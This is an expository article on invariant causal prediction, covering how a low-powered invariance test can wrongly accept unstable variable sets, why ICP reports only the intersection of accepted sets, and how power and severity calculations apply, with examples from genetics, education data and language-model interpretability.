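# Statistical power and the logic of accepting invariance when a test fails to reject

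## Invariance tests, accepted sets and statistical power

Invariance-based causal inference is a family of statistical methods for finding the causes of a quantity from data gathered under several different conditions. The relationship between an effect and its causes tends to stay the same when conditions change, while a mere correlation often does not. So an analyst looks for relationships that hold under all the conditions and treats them as possibly causal.

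Researchers can't directly observe that a relationship is unchanged, so they usually run a statistical test for change and count the relationship as stable if the test finds none. But a test can find no change because nothing changed, because there were too few data, or because it can't detect the kind of change that occurred. How much evidence of stability such a result provides matters wherever people use these methods, from genetics and education research to the study of the internal workings of neural networks.

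### Why a causal relationship survives a change of environment

Suppose that a field's wheat yield has two direct causes, rainfall and fertiliser, and that the local price of wheat depends on yields and import tariffs. Fields with the same rainfall and fertiliser should have the same distribution of yields in every country, because wheat responds to them in the same way everywhere. Price also predicts yield, perhaps very well within any one country, but a relationship fitted in one country gives wrong predictions in another with different tariffs. Predictions from rainfall alone also go wrong if farmers in one country use more fertiliser, because the same rainfall then goes with higher yields there.

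Each country is an environment, one of the conditions that the data come from, and the yield is the target. A set of variables is an invariant set if the target's conditional distribution given those variables is the same in every environment. Rainfall and fertiliser together form such a set, but price does not. They are also the target's direct causes, which make up the true causal set, S*. S* is invariant as long as no environment changes how the target comes about. A country that sows a different strain of wheat violates this condition.

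In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) explains that environments can be, for example, ten countries or consecutive blocks of time in an economic series. An environment must not act directly on the target or alter the mechanism that links the predictors to the target. Ideally, it should shift the predictors. Without such a shift, S* would still be invariant, but so would many other sets, and the comparison could not distinguish S* from them. Bühlmann traces the inference from causes to invariance back to the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Inferring causes from invariance is much more recent and riskier.

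### Testing every candidate set

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, turned that reverse step into a procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). The analyst tests every subset of the measured variables, including the empty set, for invariance. The subsets for which the test does not reject invariance are the accepted sets. ICP reports their intersection, the variables that appear in every accepted set. If the accepted sets in the wheat example were {rainfall, fertiliser} and {rainfall, fertiliser, altitude}, ICP would report rainfall and fertiliser. If the test also failed to reject invariance for {price}, the three sets would share no variables and ICP would report no causes.

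For each candidate set S, the null hypothesis (the claim that the test can reject) is that S is invariant. This means that once the variables in S are known, knowing which environment an observation came from gives no further information about the target. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, write this as "Y is independent of E given X_S", or Y ⊥ E | X_S, where Y is the target, E the environment label and X_S the values of the variables in S.

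Peters and colleagues compared normal yeast with strains in which experimenters had deleted a gene. The activity of the target gene, YMR321C, varied clearly more in the deletion strains, so the empty set, which conditions on no other genes, failed the invariance test. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only YPL273W passed. From this non-significant result, Peters and colleagues conclude that the set fulfils the invariance assumption, "at least approximately".

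They proposed two tests based on linear regression. Each gives a p-value, the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The analyst rejects the set when the p-value falls below a threshold α fixed in advance, usually 5%.

In Method I, the analyst leaves out each environment in turn, fits a regression of the target on the variables in S using data from the other environments, and predicts the outcomes in the one left out. If the set is invariant and the errors are Gaussian, the suitably scaled prediction errors follow a known distribution. This is the Chow test, a standard check on whether two samples obey the same regression. Because each environment adds a chance of a false alarm, the threshold for each test is α divided by the number of environments. The analyst rejects the set if it fails the test in any environment.

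Method II fits only one regression, on the pooled data, and tests its residuals, the gaps between the actual and predicted values. For each environment, the analyst compares the residuals inside it with those outside it, using a t-test for equal means and an F-test for equal variances. The analyst doubles the smaller of the two p-values to correct for running two tests, and also corrects for the number of environments. Method II is approximate because it ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, but it is faster and extends easily to yes-or-no outcomes.

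### Level, power and false acceptance

An invariance test can reject a set that is invariant (a type I error) or fail to reject a set that is not invariant (a type II error, or false acceptance).

| | Test rejects | Test does not reject |
|---|---|---|
| Set is invariant | type I error, probability at most α | correct acceptance |
| Set is not invariant | correct rejection, probability = power | false acceptance, probability = 1 − power |

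The threshold α is the level of the test. A valid test at the 5% level rejects a truly invariant set at most one time in twenty. Power is the probability that the test rejects when there is a departure from invariance of a given size, meaning a true difference between environments of the kind the test is designed to detect.

The level α does not limit how often a test accepts an unstable set. A test that ignores the data and rejects only when a twenty-sided die shows a one has a valid level of 5%, yet it accepts 95% of unstable sets, however unstable they are.

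Real tests do better than the die, but how much better depends on the departure from invariance, so a test has no single power. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, simulated data with known causes, ten candidate variables and five environments, at a sample size of 2,000. The test Patel settled on rejected S* in 6 to 9% of runs, slightly above its nominal 5%. It always rejected sets that lacked one of the causes, but it rejected sets containing all the causes plus one consequence of the target in only 28% of runs. A rival design rejected both kinds of wrong set every time, but it also rejected S* in at least 97% of runs, so the two error rates need to be read together.

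The usual conventions of hypothesis testing suit invariance testing badly. In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect, the company hopes to reject it, and the significance level limits how often an ineffective drug passes. In invariance testing, the analyst often hopes *not* to reject. Small samples and noisy measurements produce that result more often, and the significance level does not protect against wrongly accepting invariance. ICP still keeps one guarantee, since a valid test accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, the intersection of the accepted sets contains only true causes. Bühlmann points out, however, that this theorem does not address power. An equivalence test would reverse the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the departure from invariance is at least as large as some agreed margin.

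### Outputs, features and prompts

The same set-up applies to a neural network. At each layer, a language model represents the prompt as long lists of numbers called activations. It then outputs a score, or logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The target can be a logit difference, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is" at the point where a sentence needs its verb.

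The candidate variables are features, which are quantities computed from the activations, such as a single neuron, a direction in activation space, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set, plus an error term. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), the set has 64 times as many directions as the vector has dimensions.

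For a language model, the environments are prompt distributions. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) suggests defining them by the context in which someone asks a question, which can be a persona, a discipline, a framing or a language. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept a simple copying task fixed and varied only how common the prompt's tokens had been in the training data.

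Stability matters in practice because some findings about model internals break when the prompts change. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of model edits that came undone on paraphrases and probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) that failed under a shift of distribution. Stability can also be part of the evidence for a finding. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) isolates a component of the activations that remains stable across paraphrases. Swapping that component between two paraphrases barely changed the model's output, while swapping it between prompts with different meanings changed the output a lot. Much of the causal evidence there comes from the swaps, whereas an ICP-style invariance test uses only recorded activations and outputs from different prompt distributions.

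The translation is inexact in one respect. In the notation of Joshi and colleagues, each layer's activations are a function of the layer before, and the output is the last layer. A complete layer therefore determines the output exactly, with no noise. When the candidate set is a handful of features, the rest of the layer acts as the noise. The complete layer is invariant more or less by construction, because the network's weights are the same for every prompt. A handful of features may not be invariant, because a new kind of prompt can shift the features that the analyst left out.

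### How a wrong set passes

An invariance test can accept very many sets. Peters and colleagues applied ICP to records of 4,739 American pupils. The target was whether a pupil went on to earn a bachelor's degree. One environment contained pupils who lived closer to a four-year college than the median distance of ten miles, and the other contained pupils who lived farther away. Of 8,192 possible sets, 1,565 passed. At most one of those can be the set of direct causes. Each of the others passed for one of three reasons, and we can't tell which from the test result.

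Some wrong sets pass because they really are invariant across the environments sampled. Patel proves that adding variables to S* leaves it invariant as long as none of them is a consequence of the target. In the wheat example, {rainfall, fertiliser, altitude} correctly passes, although altitude has no direct effect on yield. Sets that lack a cause or include a consequence can also be invariant if the environments don't disturb the relevant variables. For example, a set containing price might have passed if all the countries had had the same tariffs.

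Peters and colleagues construct a neater case. The target is X₂ + X₃ plus noise, and X₃ is −X₂ plus its own noise, so X₂ cancels out of the target. One experiment sets X₂ to zero, another sets X₃ to zero, and the noise terms of X₂ and X₃ have the same distribution. The target then has the same distribution in the undisturbed data and in both experiments, so the empty set passes the invariance test even though the target has two causes. More observations would not help the test reject the empty set, but setting X₃ to five instead of zero would, because it would change the target's mean.

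Other wrong sets are not invariant, but pass because the sample is too small for the test to reject them. Patel ran a second simulation with 1,000 variables, four true causes and a preliminary screening that cut the candidates to ten. At a sample size of 500, the test accepted an average of 25 of the 210 possible four-variable sets, of which at most one could be right. It also accepted an average of 0.8 of the ten single-variable sets, all of them wrong. At 2,000, the averages fell to 4.0 and 0.0. They cover only eight simulated models, but the drop is large, and because the data were generated by the same rules at both sample sizes, it reflects the greater power of the larger sample.

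A study that fails to reject invariance can at least state how large a change it would have detected. Makou and colleagues extracted circuits, which are subnetworks that carry out a task, from prompts in different bands of token frequency, and found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed different things. They report that their transfer test had 80% power only if a circuit's advantage on its own band was at least 0.013 to 0.026 accuracy points, depending on the model, so it could easily have missed smaller advantages.

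A wrong set can also pass because the test is blind to the kind of departure that is present. Let the target rise by 2 for each unit of a predictor in one environment and fall by 1 in the other, with the same noise and the same predictor values, spread symmetrically around zero. It is hard to imagine a less stable relationship. Yet a pooled regression on equal amounts of data from each settles on a slope of 0.5, which is off by 1.5 in both environments, in opposite directions. The residuals end up with the same distribution on both sides, and Method II sees nothing at any sample size. Method I would catch the change easily, since it compares the fits themselves. (The example is adapted from Heinze-Deml and colleagues, whose version has weaker noise in one environment; a comparison of variances could pick that up.)

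Every test has some violations of invariance that it cannot detect. Heinze-Deml and colleagues also describe a test that checks whether knowing the environment improves the prediction of the target. It has no power when only the amount of noise changes between environments, because the best prediction stays the same. Detecting such a change requires a different test, and uninformative environments require different environments, while more data help only when the problem is a small sample.

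### One feature, two prompt distributions

An invented example isolates the sample-size problem. The candidate set contains one feature, a direction in the activations that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The target is the logit difference between "are" and "is". The analyst takes 50 prompts from each of two distributions, sentences from news reports and sentences from novels. Following Method II, the analyst fits one regression line to all 100 prompts and uses a t-test at the 5% level to compare the mean residuals of the news and novel prompts.

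The analyst does not know that the mean residual is 0.3 standard deviations higher for the novels than for the news. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 2 logits, the shift is 0.6 logits. For normally distributed residuals, a randomly chosen novel prompt has a larger residual than a randomly chosen news prompt about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no shift. The slope and the amount of scatter are the same in both distributions, so the only difference is in the means, which a t-test is designed to detect. The feature is not invariant, so the test should reject invariance. If the p-value is 0.2, the feature joins the accepted sets anyway and is treated the same as a feature with no shift.

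## The case for reporting only what all accepted sets share

A false acceptance like the one in the news-and-novels example need not lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the score difference between "are" and "is" has two direct causes among the model's features. A is the direction that tracks plural subjects, and B is a direction that tracks whether the sentence is part of a dialogue. Novels contain more dialogue, so a regression on A alone leaves higher residuals for them. A weak test accepts the true causal set, {A, B}, but also wrongly accepts {A}. An analyst who picks {A} as the full set of causes is wrong. ICP reports only the overlap of the two accepted sets, which is A. This result omits B, but A is a true cause.

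Peters and colleagues prove that false acceptances work this way in general. Their theorem is the best argument for giving a single passed test very little weight and reporting only what all the accepted sets share.

### A two-line proof

Write Ŝ for the set that ICP reports. Theorem 1 assumes that S* is invariant and that the test has a valid level α. Then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

In words, the chance that the report contains anything other than direct causes is at most α. The proof takes two lines:

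1. If the test accepts S*, then S* is one of the sets that ICP intersects. An intersection lies inside each of its members, so Ŝ ⊆ S*.
2. S* is invariant, so the test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof uses only the test of S*, and the analyst doesn't need to know which candidate set that is. With 13 variables, ICP runs 8,192 tests but needs no correction for their number, because as long as the test accepts S*, errors on the other 8,191 sets can't put a false variable into the report. The proof doesn't depend on power either, because power concerns only the sets that are not invariant.

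ICP reports a variable only if the test rejected every set that lacks it. Accepting a set can therefore keep a variable out of the report but can never count in its favour. The evidence for a reported variable consists entirely of rejections, and the level α limits false rejections. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024), which recasts the procedure as multiple testing, similarly says that a variable does not count as a cause if some invariant set lacks it.

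Low power adds accepted sets, and each added set can only shrink the overlap. In the wheat example, a progressively weaker test might give these results:

| Accepted sets | ICP's report |
|---|---|
| {rainfall, fertiliser} | rainfall, fertiliser |
| {rainfall, fertiliser}, {rainfall} | rainfall |
| {rainfall, fertiliser}, {rainfall}, the empty set | nothing |

The theorem's guarantee holds even for the die-rolling test. But ICP is useless with that test, because the test nearly always accepts the empty set, and ICP then reports nothing.

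Patel's simulation of 1,000 variables shows the same pattern with a real test. At a sample size of 500, the accepted sets had nothing in common, so the report was empty. At 2,000, the report contained on average 41% of the true causes and no false ones. Patel concludes that because the intersection "fails conservatively", it is the more defensible choice when nobody knows how far the wrong sets are from invariance.

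Choosing environments poorly or merging them crudely, like using small samples, can make ICP miss causes but doesn't raise its error rate. Bühlmann notes that the theorem holds even if the environments don't differ at all, in which case the empty set is invariant and ICP will usually report nothing. Finding *all* the causes requires much richer environments. Peters and colleagues prove that a separate experiment on every variable other than the target is one sufficient condition.

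### Cancelling effects and hidden causes

Most methods that infer causes from patterns of independence assume faithfulness, which means that two variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, never because two effects happen to cancel. The example in which X₂ cancels out of the target violates this assumption. A method that relies on faithfulness could rule out X₂ as a cause because it is uncorrelated with the target. ICP accepts the empty set, so its output is empty and leaves open whether X₂ is a cause.

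In the discussion published with the 2016 paper, Mooij points out that violations of faithfulness can only create additional invariant sets, so at worst they shrink the set of variables that ICP reports. Mooij calls this potentially a huge advantage, since faithfulness probably fails often in practice. But ICP has to assume that no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes, and Mooij expects that assumption to fail often too. For cases where it fails, Peters and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the reported variables are at least indirect causes of the target, but the proof requires faithfulness.

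*Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026), which presents a method for a related problem, also proves its error guarantee without faithfulness. It needs a faithfulness assumption only to show that the method finds all the parents of the variables on which the experimenters intervened. In general, this approach seems to need fewer assumptions to avoid false claims than to make true ones.

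### Simulations, pupils and yeast

Peters and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data from 100 randomly chosen settings, with 1,000 data sets in each. The models were linear with Gaussian noise and had between 5 and 40 variables. Each data set combined 100 to 500 undisturbed observations with 100 to 500 from an experiment. ICP selected a false cause in at most about 5% of data sets, and often in far fewer. Every rival method did so in 40% or more of data sets in some settings.

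The other methods don't guarantee a 5% error rate, though, and two of them were plain regressions, which nobody would expect to find causes. A procedure that always reports nothing would also have beaten them on this measure. On the other measure, how often each method found exactly the right set, ICP did best in 23 of the 100 settings, and LINGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise, did best in 54. ICP's low error rate therefore came with missed causes, though it was still competitive. Its error rate stayed low even though the simulation allowed some experiments to disturb the target itself, which the theorem assumes does not happen.

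The education data show how much the intersection can discard. For each of the 1,565 accepted sets, ICP computes a confidence interval for every variable's coefficient, then merges each variable's intervals across sets. If a variable is outside a set, its coefficient for that set is exactly zero. At the 90% level, only two merged intervals excluded zero. A higher achievement test score made a degree more likely, and having a father without a college degree made it less likely. Both variables must therefore appear in every accepted set.

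It's hard to judge how informative this result is. VanderWeele found it "hardly surprising" that test scores matter. Ding and Feller expected all 13 variables to influence graduation. If they are right, no report could have contained a false cause, with or without error control. Bhattacharya and Linton questioned the environments. Parents who value education may choose to live near a college. Distance would then be correlated with an unmeasured cause of graduation, and S* might not be invariant.

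The yeast data allow predictions to be checked, because the experimenters had deleted 1,479 genes one at a time and measured the activity of the others. Peters and colleagues used the undisturbed yeast as one environment and two thirds of the deletion strains as the other, and kept the remaining third to test the predictions. A prediction counted as right if deleting the supposed cause pushed the target gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. Six of ICP's eight predictions were right, while the rival methods got one or two right. Random guessing succeeds 9.2% of the time and would get more than four of eight right less than once in a thousand tries.

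About 800,000 of the roughly nine million checkable pairs (9.2%) met the criterion, many of them through indirect effects, and ICP identified only six of them. Its two other predictions failed the check, although Peters and colleagues had set the significance level so that the chance of even one false pair in the whole data set would be at most 5% if all the assumptions held. Either some assumptions failed or the check misclassified true effects, which is possible because each deletion was measured only once.

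Some of the accuracy came from a safeguard that is not part of the theorem. Peters and colleagues discarded any target gene for which no candidate set reached a p-value of 0.1. A truly invariant set should reach that threshold about nine times in ten, so if no set does, the gene probably violates the model. When they lowered the threshold to 0.01, only nine of Method II's 21 predictions were right. Method I went from three right out of four to six out of seven, so the drop in accuracy is specific to Method II, the approximate method. Still, the drop shows that the error rate in practice depends on the model being roughly correct.

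Later work on the yeast data mostly supports the original result. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) compared several methods and found ICP the most successful. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) introduces a method that also looks for indirect causes. The method predicted 23 pairs, of which seven were right, and the paper attributes ICP's better hit rate to an error guarantee that does not depend on power. *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* (2021) questions the scoring, because the experimenters chose to delete genes they already suspected of regulating others. If ICP ranks a pair highly in both directions, the data may contain only the deletion that tests the correct direction, so the wrong one goes unscored. The data contained the reverse deletion for only one of ICP's top ten predictions.

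### The exchange with Zhao and colleagues

In the same published discussion, Zhao, Zheng, Hastie and Tibshirani listed what they expected ICP to do when something goes wrong. The last column below shows what the theorem implies for each case.

| Problem | Expected by Zhao and colleagues | Does Theorem 1 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small sample | empty report | yes, and it permits an empty report |
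| Too few interventions | false findings | yes, false findings stay below α |
| Misspecified model or noise distribution | false findings | only if the test keeps its level |
| Environments act on the target, or a confounder is missing | every set rejected | no, S* may not be invariant |

Zhao and colleagues are right that with too few interventions, other sets besides S* will be invariant, but they are wrong to treat this as an objection, because those sets only shrink the intersection. Peters and colleagues replied that coverage does not require strong interventions or interventions of any specific type. They attributed the false findings that Zhao and colleagues had seen in a simulation to an unrepresentative run.

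Zhao and colleagues reason that a test built on the wrong noise model may be insensitive to real differences and so have low power. Low power by itself is harmless here, but their conclusion can still be right, because the wrong noise model can make the test reject S* too often. The F-test in Method II, for instance, is known to find differences in variance where there are none when the errors have heavy tails, and Stehlík and Stehlíková suspected such errors in the gene data. In Patel's simulation, the intersection contained an average of 0.38 false variables per run at a sample size of 1,000, which Patel traces to runs where the test rejected S*.

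When S* is not invariant, as when one country sows a different strain of wheat, the theorem gives no guarantee and power becomes important. If no other set is invariant either, a powerful test rejects every set, and Peters and colleagues define the report in that case as empty. A test with hardly any power accepts nearly every set, including the empty set, so the report is again empty. ICP may wrongly name price as a cause of the harvest when the test has enough power to reject the empty set and {rainfall, fertiliser} but too little to reject some set containing price. Such uneven power is realistic, since Patel's test was far better at detecting a missing cause than an added consequence.

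The same thing can happen when the analyst hasn't measured all the causes, which is the usual situation with a neural network. In the two-feature example, the analyst might leave B off the list of candidates and include a feature C that merely correlates with B. Given enough prompts, the test rejects the empty set, {A} and {C}. It may still accept {A, C}, because C stands in for B well enough to hide most of the shift. ICP then wrongly reports C as a cause of the model's output. According to Peters and colleagues, leaving out a cause is harmless if its contribution is independent of the measured causes and has the same distribution in every environment. Prompt distributions that differ in many ways at once will often break the second condition.

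Wang, Chen and Shojaie describe a failure that a more powerful test makes worse. Suppose a college admits applicants who are either rich or gifted, and that wealth and talent are unrelated in the population. Among the admitted students, wealth predicts talent, because those who are not rich had to be gifted to get in. If the environments differ in wealth, a powerful test on student records will reject the empty set and accept {wealth}, and ICP will report wealth as a cause of talent. A weak test would have accepted the empty set, and ICP would have reported no causes. Peters and colleagues conceded that this is a problem for anyone who wants to predict the effect of an intervention, though predictions for students admitted in the same way would stay valid.

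Zhao and colleagues also ran ICP on measurements of 11 signalling proteins in human cells, taken under several experimental conditions. For nine of the proteins, ICP rejected every set and reported nothing. For the other two, it identified three causes, only one of which matched a known interaction. The biologists who collected the data had recovered 15 known links with their own method. Zhao and colleagues attributed the poor results to the restriction to linear models.

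In reply, Peters and colleagues said that some of the experiments probably acted on the target proteins themselves. They recommended running ICP on every pair of conditions, correcting for the number of pairs, and combining the findings, and they reported that the results agreed reasonably well with the presumed network. Their explanation accounts for the nine empty reports, since ICP is meant to return nothing when an assumption is broken, but not for the two wrong causes. The remedy also relies on ICP returning nothing for each pair in which an experiment acted on the target protein, which again requires a test that rejects the wrong sets. The data remain difficult for newer methods. In *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026), none of the methods compared found an invariant set for PIP2, the protein for which ICP had made its one correct discovery.

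### Environments that nobody has observed

Dawid objected that the theorem's S* is ambiguous. Suppose a target has two direct causes, X₂ and X₄, and X₅ influences the target only through X₄. Suppose also that neither of the two observed environments disturbs the link between X₅ and X₄. Then {X₂, X₄} and {X₂, X₅} are both invariant, neither contains a smaller invariant set, and the analyst can't tell from the data which one holds the direct causes. The difference matters in a third environment where somebody sets X₄ directly, because X₅ then stops predicting the target. More generally, Dawid saw no reason to assume that an invariance found in the observed environments will persist in an entirely new one.

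Peters and colleagues admitted that their exposition had been confusing and restated the theorem. If a set is invariant across a larger collection of environments that includes the observed ones, then with probability at least 1 − α it contains everything ICP reports from the observed environments alone. The original proof still works because a set that is invariant across the larger collection is also invariant across the observed environments. In Dawid's example, if both sets pass, ICP can report at most X₂, which is correct whichever set is stable.

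This settles the ambiguity about S*, but only part of the worry about new environments. The restated theorem applies if some set is invariant across the larger collection, which data from the observed environments cannot establish. The report may also be of little use for prediction. X₂ is a cause of the target, but it does not predict the target reliably on its own once somebody interferes with X₄. Reporting only the overlap protects an analyst from naming false causes. Someone who needs a complete set of variables that will keep predicting the target still has to choose among the accepted sets, and the theorem does not guarantee that the chosen set will do so.

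## The case for trusting acceptance only when power is known

An analyst who wants to use one particular accepted set, rather than only what all the accepted sets share, needs its acceptance to count as evidence. According to an argument that goes back to Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of hypothesis tests with Egon Pearson in the 1930s, acceptance is evidence against the departures from invariance that the test would probably have detected, but not against any others.

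Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, collect passages from the 1950s in which Neyman argued, against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the statistician Ronald Fisher, that a test's failure to reject a hypothesis means little if the test had only a slim chance of detecting an error in it. He called it "a little rash" to treat the hypothesis as confirmed on that basis. If the chance of detection was 95% or more, he thought accepting the hypothesis was as justified as rejecting one at the usual significance level.

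Medicine has many examples of researchers accepting that there is no difference when their test had little power to detect one. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding (bleeding from swollen veins) that needed 1,800 patients by its own calculation and enrolled 100. If the difference it was looking for existed, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result. The trialists concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Similarly, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, yet the trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Thirty years later, Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, warns biologists against the same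 mistake.

### The power of the news-and-novels test

For a comparison of two means, power depends on the true difference δ, the standard deviation σ of the individual measurements, and the two sample sizes:

SE = σ √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

power ≈ Φ(|δ|/SE − 1.96)

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the observed difference. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and 1.96 is the cut-off for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The formula treats σ as known and ignores the tiny chance of a significant result in the wrong direction.

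In the news-and-novels example, n₁ and n₂ are both 50 and the true shift is 0.3 standard deviations. In these units, σ is 1, so the standard error is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. The test rejects only if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 × 0.2, or about 0.39, which is more than the true shift. Its power is Φ(1.5 − 1.96), or about 0.32. The unstable feature therefore passes about 68% of the time, compared with 95% for a perfectly stable feature, so passing is only weak evidence that a feature is stable.

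Solving the formula for sample size gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen power. For 80% power, the shift has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which requires 2 × 2.8² / 0.3², or about 175 prompts per distribution. With only 50 prompts per distribution, the minimum detectable departure at that power is 2.8 × 0.2 = 0.56 standard deviations, nearly twice the real shift of 0.3.

| Prompts per distribution | Standard error | Power against a shift of 0.3 | Minimum detectable departure (80% power) |
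|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 32% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 56% | 0.40 |
| 175 | 0.11 | 80% | 0.30 |
| 290 | 0.08 | 95% | 0.23 |

The 80% target for power is a convention. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) tabulates the sample sizes needed to reach it for small, medium and large effects in eight standard tests. Power of 80% allows one false acceptance in five, while the usual significance level allows one false rejection in twenty. Reaching Neyman's 95% would take about 290 prompts.

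Calculating power requires specifying the size of departure to detect. Lenth (2001), in *Guidelines for effective sample size determination*, plans a blood-pressure trial to detect a drop of 15 mm Hg, using a standard deviation of 20 based on experience with similar subjects. Someone testing a feature for invariance may not know how large a change in logits would matter. The minimum detectable departure is useful here because calculating it requires only the design and the noise level, and readers can then decide whether a smaller shift would worry them.

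### What raises and lowers power

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the minimum detectable departure takes four times as many prompts. More noise lowers power. If the residuals had a standard deviation of 4 logits instead of 2, the same shift of 0.6 logits would be only 0.15 standard deviations, and 50 prompts would give a power of about 12%. Part of that noise comes from the candidate set, because the residuals include the effect of every cause the set omits.

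A stronger contrast between environments can raise power more than extra data can. In the two-feature version of the example, A tracks plural subjects, B tracks dialogue, and the analyst tests {A}. Suppose each unit of B adds 2 logits, B is unrelated to A, and A has the same distribution in both corpora. If B averages 0.3 units higher in novels than in news, leaving it out produces the shift of 0.6 logits. If the analyst replaces the novels with play scripts, where B averages 0.8 units higher than in news, the shift grows to 1.6 logits, or 0.8 standard deviations. With 50 prompts per corpus, as before, the test now has 98% power.

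Theorems about which causes the data can reveal don't establish how large the departures from invariance are. In *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models*, Mey and Castro (2024) study a variant of ICP in which each environment can have its own regression coefficients. They prove that, under mild conditions, a set lacking a cause violates their invariance hypothesis for all but a negligible collection of parameter values, and that, in a simplified setting, the power of their test approaches one exponentially fast as the sample grows. Both results are reassuring about very large samples, but a nonzero departure can be tiny, so an analyst with 50 prompts still has to work out the power at that sample size.

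Testing several environments also reduces power. Suppose the analyst collects 50 prompts from each of ten corpora, and only the novels have the shift of 0.3. Method II compares the novels with the other 450 prompts, which lowers the standard error to 0.15. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, this comparison would have about 52% power. Dividing the threshold by ten, for the ten environments, cuts the power to 21%. Method II also tests the variances, so the threshold must then be halved, which leaves about 16%. In the discussion of the 2016 paper, Fine and Hudgens suggested that other corrections for multiple environments might be less conservative.

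The analyst could instead merge environments. Peters and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between identifiability, meaning how many causes the analyst could find with unlimited data, and statistical power. If the analyst merges the ten corpora into two groups of five, each group has 250 prompts and one comparison is enough. When all five corpora in one group share a shift of 0.3, the power at the 5% level is 92%. When only the novels have that shift, averaging with the four stable corpora reduces the group's shift to 0.06, and the power drops to about 10%. If news and novels are in the same group, no test compares them. Peters and colleagues would typically keep environments separate when each has enough data. Otherwise, they suggest choosing the grouping in advance, or trying several groupings with a stricter threshold.

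Power also depends on how many kinds of difference a test is designed to detect. A t-test detects only a shift in the mean, while invariance concerns the whole conditional distribution. Fine and Hudgens warned that without an assumed shape for the noise, it is unclear how to build a test that covers every kind of difference. They expected such a test to have lower power, perhaps far lower unless the sample is large. They worried that ICP would miss causes as a result. For someone relying on an accepted set, lower power also means more false acceptances. A broad test can detect differences that a t-test misses, but it may need far more data than a t-test to detect a simple shift in the mean.

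### Severity

Power is the same whether a feature barely passed or its news and novel residuals coincided almost perfectly. Mayo and Spanos consider power too coarse for this reason and propose severity, a measure that takes the observed result into account. A claim passes a severe test when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

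After a non-significant result, the claim to assess is usually that the shift is no larger than some value δ₁. Its severity is the probability of observing a larger difference than the actual one, d, if the true shift were δ₁:

severity = Φ((δ₁ − d)/SE)

This becomes the power formula when the test's cut-off of 0.39 replaces d. Whenever the feature passes, d is below the cut-off, so power is the lowest severity a pass can have. The table applies the severity formula to three possible results with 50 prompts per distribution, all with higher residuals for the novels. Power against a shift of 0.3 is 32% in every row.

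| p-value | Observed shift | Severity of "the shift is at most 0.3" | Smallest upper limit with 95% severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.38 | 35% | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 59% | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 92% | 0.35 |

The feature in the example passed with a p-value of 0.2. At 95% severity, this result supports only the claim that the shift is at most 0.59 standard deviations, or about 1.2 logits. Even a p-value of 0.9 would not quite rule out a shift of 0.3.

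Mayo and Spanos illustrate the opposite habit with a character called Ms Rosy. Her test has the same standard error of 0.2. She observes a nonsignificant value 0.3 above the null value and infers that the true discrepancy is at most 0.1, a claim with a severity of 16%. They note that the temptation to make such claims is greatest when the null hypothesis describes something desirable, such as the absence of a health risk or the truth of a model assumption. Researchers often want invariance to hold as well.

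*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* criticises the measure because it converges as the sample grows only if the required severity rises too. This is a problem for anyone who wants a decision rule that is eventually always right, but it matters less for an analyst interpreting one passing result.

### Power computed from the observed effect

An analyst who does not know the true shift gains no information by putting the observed one into the power formula, because the result, called "observed power", is only the p-value in another form. In a two-sided z-test, a p-value of 0.2 always means that the observed difference is 1.28 standard errors, so the formula always gives Φ(1.28 − 1.96), or 25%, whether the test used 50 prompts or 50,000. Articles advocating power calculations after the experiment had nevertheless appeared in 19 applied journals listed by Hoenig and Heisey (2001) in *The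 Abuse of Power*, and two of those journals asked authors for the calculations.

At a p-value of exactly 0.05, observed power is about 50%, and it falls as the p-value rises. A feature that passes this test therefore can't have high observed power. The measure also ranks passes backwards. Higher observed power is supposed to make a pass more convincing, but it goes with a smaller p-value, which is stronger evidence *against* invariance.

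The problem with observed power is the source of the effect size, not the timing of the calculation. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) likewise cautions that criticism of observed power does not extend to every power analysis done after data collection. If 0.3 is the shift that would matter for the purpose at hand, the power to detect it is 32% both before and after the experiment.

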